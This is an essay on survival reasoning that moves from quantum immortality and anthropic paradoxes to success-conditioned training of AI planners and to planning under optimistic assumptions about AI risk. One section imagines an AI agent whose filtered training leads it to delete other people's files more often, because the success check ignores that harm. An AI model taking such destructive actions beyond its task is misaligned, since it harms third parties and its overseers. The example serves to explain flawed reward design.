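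*Schrödinger's Rabbits* (Bruce, 2004) quotes three conditions that Tegmark set: the device must be quantum, it must kill you before you can learn the result, and it must be almost certain to kill rather than injure you. Few real accidents meet these conditions.

Some people go further and conclude that nobody ever experiences their own death, an idea known as quantum immortality. Everett firmly believed it, according to a biography quoted in *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses* (2023). Tegmark doesn't believe it, and has pointed out that if it were true, he should expect to find himself the oldest person on the planet. He has also pointed out that people usually lose awareness gradually as they die.

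### David Lewis and the cat

The philosopher David Lewis defended the gambler's reasoning in a 2001 lecture, *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?* The cat sits in a box with a poison that will escape if an atom decays. Lewis asked what the cat should expect to experience. Being dead isn't an experience, so he thought the cat should ignore the branches where it dies and be confident of surviving.

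Lewis had believed something like this since about 1960, when he read a story about a company that claimed to transport its customers by matter transmitter but actually made a duplicate at the destination and killed the original. If the killing was painless, Lewis didn't think this was very nefarious. In a letter quoted in the University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction*, he wrote that "one surviving branch is good enough."

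Lewis didn't find the idea comforting, though. Surviving every danger doesn't mean staying healthy, and Boing Boing's *The thought experiment that says you can't die (from your own perspective)* reports that he expected an endless decline that always stops just short of death. Suppose a gun misses 50% of the time, kills 49% of the time and maims 1% of the time. After one round, about 2% of the survivors have been maimed. After fifty rounds, 63% of the few survivors have been maimed at least once.

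David Papineau's *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat* mainly answers the philosopher Peter J. Lewis, but it also applies to David Lewis. Peter Lewis imagines that someone invites you to join the cat for an hour and may punish you if you refuse. Suppose an unharmed life is worth 100, death is worth 0, and refusing is worth 80 on average. If you consider only your living successors, getting in is worth 100 and you should do it, but if you consider every branch in proportion to its weight, getting in is worth 50 and you should stay out.

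Papineau looks for a reason to consider only living successors. One possible reason is that only experiences have value, so a branch where you experience nothing can't be bad. He answers that such a branch is still worse than one where you have good experiences, and that choices depend on such comparisons. Another problem is that ignoring outcomes without experience would make ordinary Russian roulette acceptable even if there were only one world.

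Another possible reason for ignoring these outcomes is that whoever comes out of the box will be certain they survived. Papineau replies that you have to decide before you get in, when the chance of survival is still 50%. A recent defence of the gambler, *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, objects that many worlds contains only weights, not chances, because every outcome definitely happens. The two sides disagree about how those weights should guide a choice. The objection to calling this a 50% chance is fair, but it doesn't justify ignoring half of the weight.

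### The experience that disappears

Jacques Mallah argues that gamblers confuse the survivors' share of the remaining experience, which is always all of it, with the amount of experience that remains. In *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (2009), he compares branches to distant planets in a universe so large that it contains exact copies of you. Suppose a thousand copies each play with an ordinary revolver that kills half the time. After ten rounds, about one copy is left to remember ten lucky escapes, and the rest are dead.

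With branches, weight takes the place of the number of copies. After one round of the quantum game:

share of your remaining experience that belongs to a survivor = ½ ÷ ½ = 100%

amount of your experience that remains = ½ of what there was

Mallah asks us to suppose that the unlucky copies bleed to death over several minutes. During that time, it is obvious that playing was a mistake. The survivors gain nothing when the others die, since no experience passes from the dead to the living. An instant death leaves the survivors in the same condition, so a quicker gun can't make playing a good idea.

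Events in one branch don't affect what happens in another, so a gambler would be wrong to insist that the surviving branch takes over all the experience both branches would have had. Mallah adds that if a single branch held as much experience as you had before the split, an ordinary measurement that killed nobody would double the total, and measuring particles would create people as effectively as having babies does.

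This shows that something is lost, but not that a selfish gambler has to care about the loss. Mallah admits that no set of desires is correct or incorrect. He says only that the many enthusiasts he has argued with turned out to want more experience and hadn't realised the game would reduce it.

### What to expect and what to value

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* separates the question of what will happen from the question of what I will find myself experiencing. It treats the second question as conditional, like asking what sort of home I could give a child if I had one. Branches where I am dead are irrelevant to what my successors will experience, just as branches where I have no child are irrelevant to the question about the home.

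But to decide whether to play, we also need to decide what matters. Knowing that the survivors will be fine isn't enough, just as knowing what home a child would have isn't enough to decide whether to have a child.

Even if the gambler is right to expect to hear a click, his daughter still finds his body in half of the branches by weight, and she does experience it. The paper accepts this. Its defence covers only the value a person gets from their own experience, and it says that someone who wants to survive for their family's sake may care more about what will happen than about what they will experience.

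It would be odd if a bigger gamble escaped this objection just because nobody grieves after extinction. A gun that killed a man and his daughter would spare her the grief of losing him, but it would also take away the rest of her life, so it shouldn't be less objectionable than one that killed only him. Papineau notices a similar problem with any theory on which branches exist only where there are minds to experience them. Under such a theory, getting into the box could count as dangerous because other people would see you die, while an action that would probably destroy all sentient life could count as safe.

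The gambler can count on a survivor only if many worlds is true, and in that case the losses may be harder to dismiss because they really happen. Someone who drives home drunk and hits nobody kills a pedestrian in other branches. The philosopher David Wallace, a leading defender of many worlds, thinks the theory mostly shouldn't change how we act, according to 80,000 Hours' *David Wallace on the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics and its implications*.

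### Whether death costs the dead anything

People can claim that the dead have nothing to complain about without appealing to quantum physics. The blogger Nicholas Decker uses this claim in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* to argue for developing artificial general intelligence, even at a substantial risk of human extinction. He says that we are all going to die anyway, and that only such a technology could plausibly prevent it. He calls extinction "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen".

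The Greek philosopher Epicurus gave the underlying argument about 2,300 years ago. He said that death is nothing to us because while we exist it hasn't come, and when it comes we no longer exist. Decker likewise thinks that we fear death while we are alive but are indifferent to it afterwards. He compares death to falling asleep.

The usual reply is that death harms people by depriving them of the good life they would otherwise have had. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that a misfortune needn't feel bad. If a brain injury left an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented baby, he wouldn't suffer, but most people would say something terrible had happened to him.

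Epicureans ask when the harm of death occurs, since a living person hasn't yet lost anything and a dead person isn't there to lose it. Defenders of the deprivation view can answer by comparing whole lives. On their view, a good life that ends at 30 is worse for the person than the same life continued happily to 80, even if we can't identify a moment when the harm occurs. Epicureans also point out that nobody minds having missed the centuries before they were born. Nagel replied that someone born much earlier would have been a different person, but the same person could have died later. Philosophers still argue about both replies.

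Decker can't fully rely on Epicurus, because his own argument also needs longer life to be a benefit. If losing forty years isn't bad for a person, it is hard to see why gaining a thousand would be worth a risk. It wouldn't help him to reply that years are good while we live them and that not existing counts as zero, because an early death would then replace something good with zero, which is what the deprivation view holds. If the eight billion people alive today have forty years left on average, extinction tomorrow would deprive them of 320 billion years of life.

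We can calculate how many years of life are worth risking for the chance of gaining more. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence does such a calculation and counts early deaths as losses. A commenter on Decker's post makes the related point that if only people alive today matter, bringing their deaths forward is "a really big deal".

### Promising to create people

The gambler leaves out people who will die. Bostrom invented cases in which people who may never be born seem to have an equally strange effect on what we should expect. These cases rely on the self-sampling assumption, which is that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who ever live.

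In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001), Adam and Eve are the first two humans. They want to sleep together, but they know that if Eve becomes pregnant, they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry. If there is no child, they are certain to be among the first two people, because there are only two. If there are going to be two billion people, a random pick has only a one in a billion chance of being among the first two. With an ordinary chance of pregnancy of one half:

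chance of pregnancy, given that they are the first two = (½ × 1/1,000,000,000) ÷ (½ × 1/1,000,000,000 + ½ × 1)

This is about one in a billion.

To avoid hunting, Adam then firmly resolves with Eve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The ordinary chance of such a deer is one in ten thousand, but if none comes, the couple will now have billions of descendants. By the same calculation, the odds are about 100,000 to 1 that the deer will come. To expect the trick to work ten times, Adam would have to intend to have about 10⁴⁰ descendants, as Bostrom notes in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*.

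Our own descendants might be able to try something similar. In the case that Bostrom calls UN++, an all-powerful world government learns that bursts of gamma rays may soon damage human settlements, though without wiping anyone out completely. Each burst has a 90% chance of happening. The government resolves that if a burst happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the number of people who ever live. If it promises to multiply that number by 1,000, people alive at the time should reason like this about a single burst:

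| | Ordinary probability | Relative chance of being born this early | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | 0.9 | 1/1,000 | 0.0009 |
| No burst | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The chance of a burst is 0.0009 ÷ 0.1009, or about 0.9%, so the promise seems to have lowered it from 90% without physically affecting the stars.

The UN++ result depends on the self-sampling assumption. Someone who also accepts the self-indication assumption starts by giving the burst a thousand times more weight, because it would lead to a thousand times as many people, and the chance goes back to 90%. Bostrom objects to the self-indication assumption with the case of the presumptuous philosopher, who tells physicists not to bother with an experiment because the theory with a trillion times more observers is almost certainly true. The UN++ result also requires that there are no aliens we might have found ourselves among, and that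 the government is nearly certain to keep its promise.

Bostrom denies that even self-sampling would give anyone magical powers. Adam's resolution is at most a sign that a deer is coming, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain but doesn't cause it. An observer outside the sample would still put the chance of a deer at one in ten thousand. If Adam and Eve had lived and tried the trick, they would almost certainly have seen no deer. We can say so because we know that many people were born after them. They didn't know that, so it would have been reasonable, though mistaken, for them to expect the deer.

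The same applies to the world government. It may be able to make the promise, and the promise may be good news, but it doesn't follow that the government can stop the bursts. Evidential decision theory would still recommend the promise if the bursts were bad enough. Causal decision theory would reject it, at least if we don't count the coincidence itself as a kind of causation. Bostrom still calls the advice to Adam and Eve deeply counterintuitive, and suggests looking for a version of self-sampling that doesn't compare us with every observer who ever lives.

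### Choosing a policy instead

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011), Stuart Armstrong asks which policy would be best if everyone in the same position followed it, rather than which observer you are likely to be. He uses the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds and takes into account that identical people will make the same choice.

Armstrong's main example is Sleeping Beauty. Researchers toss a fair coin and put her to sleep. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after making her forget the first waking. Philosophers disagree about whether she should put the chance of heads at a half or a third when she wakes. Armstrong instead asks the most she should pay if, each time she wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

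Call the price *x*. If all her winnings go to a single cause, she buys two coupons after tails and one after heads, so the policy of buying is worth

½ × 2(1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*,

and she should pay up to about 67p. If she cares about the average result per waking, the second coupon adds nothing to the average, and the policy is worth

½ × (1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*) = ½ − *x*,

so she should pay no more than 50p. The two versions of Beauty agree about the coin but care about different things. The first bets like someone who follows the self-indication assumption, and the second like someone who follows self-sampling.

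The method makes UN++ much less mysterious. Suppose a burst has a 90% chance of happening whether or not the government makes its promise, and would do 100 billion units of harm. Without the promise, 100 billion people will ever live, so the harm from a burst would average one unit per person. With the promise, a burst would lead to 100 trillion people, so the same harm would average a thousandth of a unit each. Someone who cares only about average welfare will like the promise because the extra happy people dilute the harm, even though the promise doesn't prevent any of it.

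Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion about the doomsday argument. An average utilitarian may bet as if extinction were unusually likely, because a pound adds less to average welfare in a larger population. But that is no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary evidence suggests.

His theory doesn't specify what people should value, and he doesn't claim it is the ideal decision theory. But under his theory, the cases in which everyone dies keep their ordinary probability, so the gambler can't ignore them without explaining why those lives don't matter.

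## Machine planners that copy successful runs

Engineers often train an AI system by discarding its failed attempts at a task and having it copy what it did in the successful ones. Researchers call this success conditioning. It is close to a survival argument but much easier to check, because a machine can attempt the same task thousands of times and researchers can count its failures.

### Copying what worked

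A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. To improve a policy by success conditioning, engineers do the following:

1. Run the policy many times and record every situation and action.
2. Keep only the runs that reached the goal.
3. Train a new policy to predict the actions in those runs.

If the training works perfectly, the new policy does in each situation what the old one did there on the occasions when it went on to succeed. By Bayes' rule:

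new probability of an action = old probability × (success rate after that action ÷ average success rate in that situation)

Of the hundred hikers at the gorge, half crossed at dusk and half waited. Of those who crossed at dusk, 60% got home, compared with 72% of those who waited, so 30 of the 66 survivors had crossed at dusk and 36 had waited. A policy that copies the survivors crosses at dusk 45% of the time instead of 50%, which raises the success rate from 66% to about 66.5%. The planner does a little better than the original hiker because it copies when the survivors crossed, not just the fact that they all did.

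The idea grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get more reward. Most such systems learn to predict reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed making reward an input instead, as a command to get a certain amount of reward within a certain time. After any run, the system can treat its actions as an example of how to get the reward it got. Every stretch of the run can serve as an example, so a run of 1,000 steps supplies about half a million.

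*Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) proposed much the same idea at the same time. Kumar and his coauthors pointed out that a mediocre run is a perfect demonstration of how to get a mediocre score. Their system picks a target score, acts, labels the run with its actual score, retrains, and raises the target. It worked fairly well but was some way behind the best methods.

Two years later, in *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. It learned to predict each action from what had happened so far and the total reward still to come in the run, called the return. To use it, you enter the return you want and subtract each reward as it arrives. Trained only on random walks around a network of points, it could find the shortest route. On tasks such as Atari video games and simulated robots,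 it matched or beat leading methods for learning from a fixed set of recorded runs. Chen and colleagues wrote that the model "simply outputs the optimal actions".

Engineers now widely use success conditioning to fine-tune language models (train them further for particular tasks). *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it a standard way to train language models that act as agents. For *Marathoner* (2026), researchers had a large model attempt tens of thousands of tasks, then trained a smaller model on the 40,820 runs that passed every automated test. A model can also learn from its own successful runs. In the first round of training for *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), only 221 of 1,320 runs passed the filter. The improved model then produced new runs for a second round.

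### The lucky runs

A run may succeed by luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, used a simple gambling game to show how copying such runs can go wrong. The recorded player picks each of three actions a third of the time. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose money on average. One of these pays 1 half the time and loses 6 the other half, for an average of −2.5.

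Suppose we ask a planner for a return of 1. The safe action appears in the runs that earned 1 twice as often as the gamble does, because it always pays 1 and the gamble does so only half the time. The planner therefore plays safe two-thirds of the time and gambles the rest. Its average return is:

−2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = about −0.17

More data won't help, because the successful runs, those that earned 1, never include one in which the gamble lost.

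The problem is worse if the safe action cannot reach the target. Suppose a safe action returns 1, while a gamble returns 10 with a probability of 5% and −2 otherwise. The gamble's expected value is 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 2 = −1.4. If we try each action 500 times, about 25 runs will return 10, and all of them will be gambles. A planner asked for a return of 10 will therefore always gamble, and it will lose 2 about nineteen times in twenty.

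A survival argument does not justify this planner's gamble. Every run that earned 10 contains the gamble, and the gamble did cause those runs to earn 10. Gambling would be the right choice if any return below 10 were worthless, just as pulling the goalkeeper is right for a hockey team that is about to lose. But here a return of 1 is much better than a return of −2, and the planner's target does not reflect that difference.

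Paster and colleagues proved a theorem about which goals this kind of planner can reach every time. Assume that it has unlimited data, learns perfectly and remembers everything that has happened in the run. Then it can reliably reach a goal only if, at every step:

P(next situation | history) = P(next situation | history, goal reached)

In other words, we must not be able to infer anything about how the environment behaved from the fact that a run reached the goal. A return of 1 fails this test, because if we know a gambler earned 1, we know the gamble paid off. The requirement about memory was added after another research team found a counterexample to the original version.

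Their own method, ESPER, is meant to remove luck from the labels. One network groups runs by what the player did. A second network uses the groups to predict what the environment will do next, and the training penalises any grouping that improves those predictions. ESPER then labels each run with the average return of its group, and a policy learns to aim for those averages. In the gambling game, even a winning run of the second gamble gets a label of −2.5.

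The authors compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. The highest possible score on every task was 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling game | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games came from a strong player, and half from one who stacked pieces on the right, relying on the opponent not to block. Both sometimes won, so a planner that copies winners will also copy some of this gambling. In the sliding puzzle 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better with all five million recorded steps than with 5% of them.

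This problem had mostly stayed hidden in earlier tests because Atari games and simulated robots behave almost the same way every time, so a sequence of actions that worked once usually works again. Schmidhuber had noticed the danger, however, and for random environments he suggested training on expected rewards, or telling the system what time it was, so that a few lucky experiences wouldn't mislead it.

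### Why copying success never lowers the success rate

Copying successful runs can still be reasonable despite the gambling results. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate, even in a random environment. Conditioning is exact when the new policy perfectly matches the actions in the successful runs. The proof also requires success to be a yes-or-no outcome.

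This follows from the formula for the new policy, which makes an action more likely if its success rate is above average and less likely if it is below. Lucky runs don't change this, because an action that sometimes succeeds by luck still has to succeed more often than average to become more likely. In a task with many steps, making a better choice at each step can't lower the overall success rate.

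Russo also showed that the new policy is the exact solution to a cautious optimisation problem, which is to get the biggest estimated gain in success without moving more than a certain distance from the old policy. This distance, called the chi-squared divergence, is calculated by squaring the change in each action's probability, dividing by the old probability and adding up the results. Raising an action's probability from 40% to 50% adds only 0.025 to the distance, but raising it from 1% to 50% adds 24, so big moves towards rarely tried actions use up far more of the allowed distance.

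The data set the limit on this distance, through a quantity that Russo calls action-influence. It measures how much the success rate depends on which action the old policy happens to take:

action-influence = (standard deviation of the actions' success rates ÷ average success rate)²

His main identity is that, in every situation, the relative gain, the distance moved and the action-influence are all equal. In symbols:

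*A*(*s*, π₊) / *V*(*s*) = χ²(π₊ ‖ π₀) = *I*(*s*)

Here *s* is the situation, π₀ is the old policy and π₊ is the new one. *V*(*s*) is the old policy's success rate from that situation, and *A*(*s*, π₊) is the gain from using the new policy for the next action and the old one after that. For the hikers, the two success rates average 66%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, so the action-influence is (6/66)², or about 0.008. The success rate therefore rises by about 0.8% of its old value, from 66% to 66.5%.

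Engineers can measure how much a policy has changed without running new trials, and if it has hardly changed, they know it has hardly improved.

Russo's example is a choice between two slot machines, one that pays out with probability 0.495 and one that pays out with probability 0.505. The old policy plays each half the time and wins half the time. The new policy plays them with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, which raises its success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always playing the better machine would give 0.505, so copying success closes only 1% of the gap.

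But the method can also change a policy sharply. Suppose that only 1% of runs include some step X, and that no run succeeds without it. Every success then contains X, as in a survival argument, so the action-influence is 99 and the new policy always does X. This is the best way to raise the success rate, but the planner will do X even if it causes harm that the definition of success leaves out.

### When success is the wrong measure

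These two results are consistent, even though one seems to be evidence against the method and the other evidence for it. In the first gambling game, success meant a return of exactly 1. The original player achieved that 50% of the time across all three actions. A planner that copies the successful runs achieves it 83% of the time, because it plays safe two-thirds of the time and wins half of its gambles. The success rate rises, as Russo's theorem requires, but the average return is still negative because the planner treats a heavy loss as no worse than any other failure.

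For tasks with scores instead of yes-or-no results, Russo describes a definition of success that keeps the original objective. Returns are rescaled to range from 0 to 1, and each run counts as a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return, so a rescaled return of 0.25 gives a 25% chance. The overall chance of success is then proportional to how far the average return is above the minimum.

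In the 10-point gamble, the safe action's return of 1 is a quarter of the way from −2 to 10, so it succeeds 25% of the time. The gamble succeeds 5% of the time. If the old policy chose each action half the time, the two definitions of success lead to very different planners:

| Policy | How often it gambles | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | −0.2 |
| Copies runs that earned 10 | 100% | −1.4 |
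| Copies runs that won the lottery | 17% | 0.6 |

In practice, engineers often count a run as successful if its score is above some threshold. Russo shows that this can be better or worse than the lottery. A threshold may separate good actions from bad ones more sharply, but the actions that pass it may not be those with the best averages. He illustrates this with a hundred slot machines that pay between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5 but usually pay close to 0 or close to 1. The other reliably pays about 0.9. With a typical unreliable machine, the chances of passing two different thresholds are:

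| Threshold | Typical unreliable machine | Reliable machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30% | 92% |
| 0.99 | 6% | 1.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, copying successful runs favours the reliable machine, and Russo finds that thresholds like this can do much better than the lottery. At 0.99, it favours the unreliable machines, and the reliable one looks worse than all the others. A very high threshold can therefore favour volatility over quality. For the same reason, a survival argument about a superb future, rather than a merely tolerable one, could favour reckless policies.

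Researchers have met a related problem when treating planning as a question about probability, an approach explained in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018). We assume that a run went well and infer which actions it probably contained. In the standard version, the probability that a run went well is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its return.

If the environment has no randomness, this works well. Otherwise the planner becomes far too optimistic, because supposing that things went well also changes the probabilities of events it can't control. For an action that ends the run, its score is:

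log(average of *e*^return)

The safe action scores 1. The 10-point gamble scores log(0.05 × *e*¹⁰ + 0.95 × *e*⁻²), which is about 7, so the planner gambles more than 99% of the time. Given that it gambled and the run went well, it also calculates a chance of over 99.9% that it won, although the true chance is 5%.

Levine compares this to assuming that the planner can influence the environment as well as its own actions. The usual correction holds the environment's probabilities at their true values and lets only the policy change. The gamble's score is then its ordinary average of −1.4, and the planner chooses the safe action about 92% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the optimism as "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature".

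Russo's theorem also helps explain this case. The method weights runs exponentially, so a return of 10 counts about 8,000 times as much as a return of 1. The planner is improving the average of that exponential measure, which is not the intended goal.

### Copying success again and again

A single round of copying may achieve little, as with the two slot machines, but engineers can run the new policy, filter its runs and train again. Russo left open whether repeating this eventually leads to the best policy. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, October 2026) proved that it does for a broad class of problems. An earlier team had proved a similar result for an equivalent method, but did not say how many rounds it would take.

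The proof assumes that there are a finite number of situations and actions, and that the planner cannot collect reward forever by repeating the same situations. The initial policy must have some chance of earning a reward from every situation. Each update must be exact, so the theorem doesn't cover errors from limited data or imperfect training.

Even then, the process finds only the best policy that uses actions the initial policy sometimes takes. An action that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. If none of the hikers has ever blown a whistle to call for help, copying the survivors will never lead anyone to do so, however many rounds there are.

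Copying successful runs can also be slow. With the slot machines that pay out at rates of 0.495 and 0.505, the planner needs about 230 rounds before it plays the better one 99% of the time. For problems with a single step, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. For longer tasks, Brun and Sun could prove only a much weaker upper limit on the number of rounds, and that limit can be enormous. They say that this slowness can be an advantage, since a policy that changes gradually is more stable.

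Repetition largely solves the problem of luck in the first gambling game. After one round, the planner plays safe two-thirds of the time. In the next round, the gamble again fails half the time, so the planner chooses it even less often afterward. After ten rounds, the planner plays safe 99.9% of the time and its average return is almost 1. But this works only because the safe action also meets the target. If the target is a return of 10, the planner always gambles after the first round.

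### Harms that the filter leaves out

A success-conditioned planner responds to the probabilities of success but ignores any harm done along the way, unless the definition of success accounts for that harm.

Suppose an AI agent has two ways to do a computing job. One finishes the job 50% of the time. The other finishes it 60% of the time, but sometimes deletes other people's files to make room. If the agent uses the second method in 10% of its runs, and the filter checks only whether it finished the job, the new policy will use that method 12% of the time. After 25 rounds, it will use it 91% of the time. The success rate will have risen from 51% to 59%, as the theorem implies, but nothing in the training data will mark the deletions as harmful.

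Many engineers add conditions to the filter, but these exclude only the problems they thought to check for. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains language models for weather reporting, keeps a run only if the answer is fully correct and the model used the required tool. About 32% of the smaller model's runs passed, and 55% of the larger one's. Among those, it gives priority to runs with fewer errors and shorter answers. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), researchers drew four attempts at each question and favoured questions where the attempts agreed, to avoid rewarding "a lucky guess".

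Judging a whole run by its result is also crude. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* examined 20 failed runs and found that at most 24% of the steps were mistakes. It used a second model to pick out the good steps and trained on those as well, which improved performance. Successful runs can likewise contain bad steps, and filtering only by result will keep them.

Russo's guarantee also needs the recorded situation to include whatever influenced the choice of action. This is easy when a planner learns from its own runs, but harder when it copies people, who may have known things the records leave out. If a ranger held a rope for every hiker who got across at dusk, and nobody wrote that down, a planner that copied those hikers might send people across alone. It would be confusing finding X with making X happen, as happened when the incompetent worlds copied the competent ones.

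People who reason from surviving worlds imagine some futures in which we survive and look for what those futures have in common. They have no records of real trials, so an action appears in their set as often as they think of it. A planner, by contrast, can safely discard its failures because real trials have already determined how often each action appears among its successes.

Suppose someone who has never seen the gorge imagines ten hikers getting home. A desperate crossing at dusk makes a better story than a cold night spent waiting, so they imagine nine of the ten crossing at dusk. If real hikers copied those proportions, about 61% of them would get home, compared with 66% before anyone offered them advice.

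## Planning on the assumption that success is possible

Imagined successes are poor evidence about what works, but people often plan sensibly by assuming that they will succeed. A climber, a card player, a hiker and a researcher can all have good reasons to do so, most of which don't require believing that success is likely.

### When the assumption does no harm

The philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe*, imagines that he is stuck while climbing in the Alps and can escape only by a terrible leap. He has never tried one like it, so he has no evidence that he can do it. Confidence will steady his feet, but if he doubts himself he will hesitate until he is exhausted, jump in despair and fall. James concludes that the wise climber believes what he wants to be true, because here "faith creates its own verification".

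Suppose he has a 70% chance of landing safely if he is confident and a 40% chance if he is afraid. Since he has to jump either way, believing his chance is 95% does him no harm. But if he could instead wait for a rescue party that would save him 80% of the time, the same belief could get him killed.

James excluded from this any fact that doesn't depend on our wishes, such as the movements of the stars or the events of the past, because wishing can only cloud our judgement of it. The width of the gap is one such fact. Another is whether a particular method would keep a superintelligence under control, though a hopeful researcher may work harder to find one that would.

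A card player can assume success without believing in it. In Magic: The Gathering, players use creatures and spells to bring each other's life points down to zero. *Playing Ahead Playing Behind* (2015), a strategy column from the game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, describes a professional match that Craig Jones was losing to Olivier Ruel. Jones drew a damaging spell that he could have used to destroy Ruel's best creature, only to lose a few turns later. Instead, he used it on Ruel, which left Ruel with three points, and then drew a card that dealt the last three. According to Star City Games' *Playing From Behind*, aiming the spell at Ruel was the right play, even though Jones would have missed the card he needed more than 90% of the time and nobody would have noticed.

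Players call this playing to your outs. Suppose a losing player's only out is a card that comes up in one game out of twelve. Preparing for that card raises his chance of winning when it comes up from 20% to 60%, which raises his overall chance from 1.7% to 5%. He can ignore the other eleven games when he plans because he loses them whatever he does, all losses are equally bad, and his choices don't change the order of the deck.

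People who plan backwards suppose that they have reached a goal to find out what reaching it would take. A hiker who wants to be home by eight works out that she must cross the bridge by six and leave the summit by two. She can then check whether that is possible. The LessWrong writer Raemon recommends this method in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024) for the puzzle game Baba Is You, where the objects that are easiest to push often have nothing to do with the solution.

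Researchers often have to assume that there will be time for their work to matter. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord considers writing a book that would need about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving sooner at about one in five. Transformative AI here means AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. The book therefore has about 80% of the value it would have if he were sure there was enough time.

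Ord can ignore the worlds where the book comes out too late when he chooses its chapters, since no choice would help in those worlds. But he has to count them when he decides whether to write it. If the book would be worth 100 in time and has a 20% chance of being too late, its expected value is 80, which beats a quick project worth 70 but not one worth 90. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of transformative AI within five years should value the book at 50.

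### Death With Dignity

People who assume something for the sake of a plan can easily end up believing it. Yudkowsky attacked this habit in "Death With Dignity", an essay posted on LessWrong on 1 April 2022. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard, and that people should aim to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity".

Near the end of the essay, an imaginary reader asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke, given the date. Yudkowsky answers, "Why, of course!" and then tells the reader to decide by working out what is true. A colleague at MIRI later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only this answer and the title were jokes. The title announced a new strategy that MIRI had not adopted. Yudkowsky had also talked about dying with dignity in serious conversations the year before.

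So his pessimism was sincere, though he didn't literally mean that our chances were "0%". Not everyone at MIRI was as gloomy. In a survey about a year earlier, five of its researchers gave estimates of the chance of disaster that ranged from 66% to 98%.

Another imaginary reader has a clever scheme for saving the world and thinks he should act as if it will work, since we're all dead anyway if it doesn't. Yudkowsky disagrees and gives several reasons, which are worth judging separately.

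He thinks the reader is wrong about what surviving worlds look like. In his view, people survive in worlds where they face how bad things are and keep improving their slim chances, until something turns out to be easier than they expected. They can then use that luck because they have kept their resources and still see their situation accurately. Someone who has bet everything on one particular piece of luck probably can't use a different one.

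Suppose there are twenty possible lucky breaks, each with a 0.5% chance of happening, and at most one of them will. A person who prepares for only one has a 50% chance of making use of it if it happens, so her chance of success is 0.25%. Someone who prepares generally has only a 10% chance of making use of whichever break happens, but he can try with any of the twenty, so his chance is 1%. If one break had a 9% chance of happening and the total stayed at 10%, preparing only for that break would give her a 4.5% chance of success, while his would still be 1%.

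Yudkowsky is also arguing from surviving worlds here. Clear thinking, like a written plan, might be common among survivors without being what saved them. But he explains how it would help, and keeping your beliefs accurate does little harm if he is wrong.

He also objects that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they meet a fact that would doom them, they assume it away. If three independent assumptions each have a 10% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.1%. A plan that needs all three, and would then work half the time, has a 0.05% chance of success. A dull plan with a 0.2% chance is four times as likely to work, but it looks hopeless to someone who hasn't kept track of how unlikely their assumptions are.

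Yudkowsky had made this point in 2017, in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In this dialogue, an investor called Amber worries about a company whose trading drones aren't secure, and a security expert called Coral explains why the project is almost certain to fail. Amber wonders whether to assume that everything Coral says is false, as she does whenever winning starts to look unlikely. Coral can imagine someone making one such assumption in a lifetime, but calls doing it more often "sheer madness".

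Mathematically, a person can rely on three unlikely assumptions if her plan still beats her other options after she multiplies their probabilities. If the assumptions tend to be true together, their joint probability can also be much higher than 0.1%. Yudkowsky's limit of one is a rule of thumb for people who don't keep track of the combined probability, which he thinks is nearly everybody who reasons this way.

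His next objection is that schemes for controlling AI are less likely to work than they seem. He expects the field to be like rocketry or computer security, but worse, because nobody can fully test a superintelligence before facing it. If a scheme at first seems to have a 40% chance of working, he puts its real chance at about zero. Even one that seemed certain to him might work only half the time.

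A scheme can look promising to experts and still be unlikely to work. Suppose one scheme in a hundred would work, and experts find 90% of the good schemes promising, but also 20% of the bad ones. Among a thousand schemes, they will like 9 of the 10 good ones and 198 of the 990 bad ones, so a scheme they like has about a 4% chance of working. The result depends on how rare good schemes are, which more optimistic researchers dispute.

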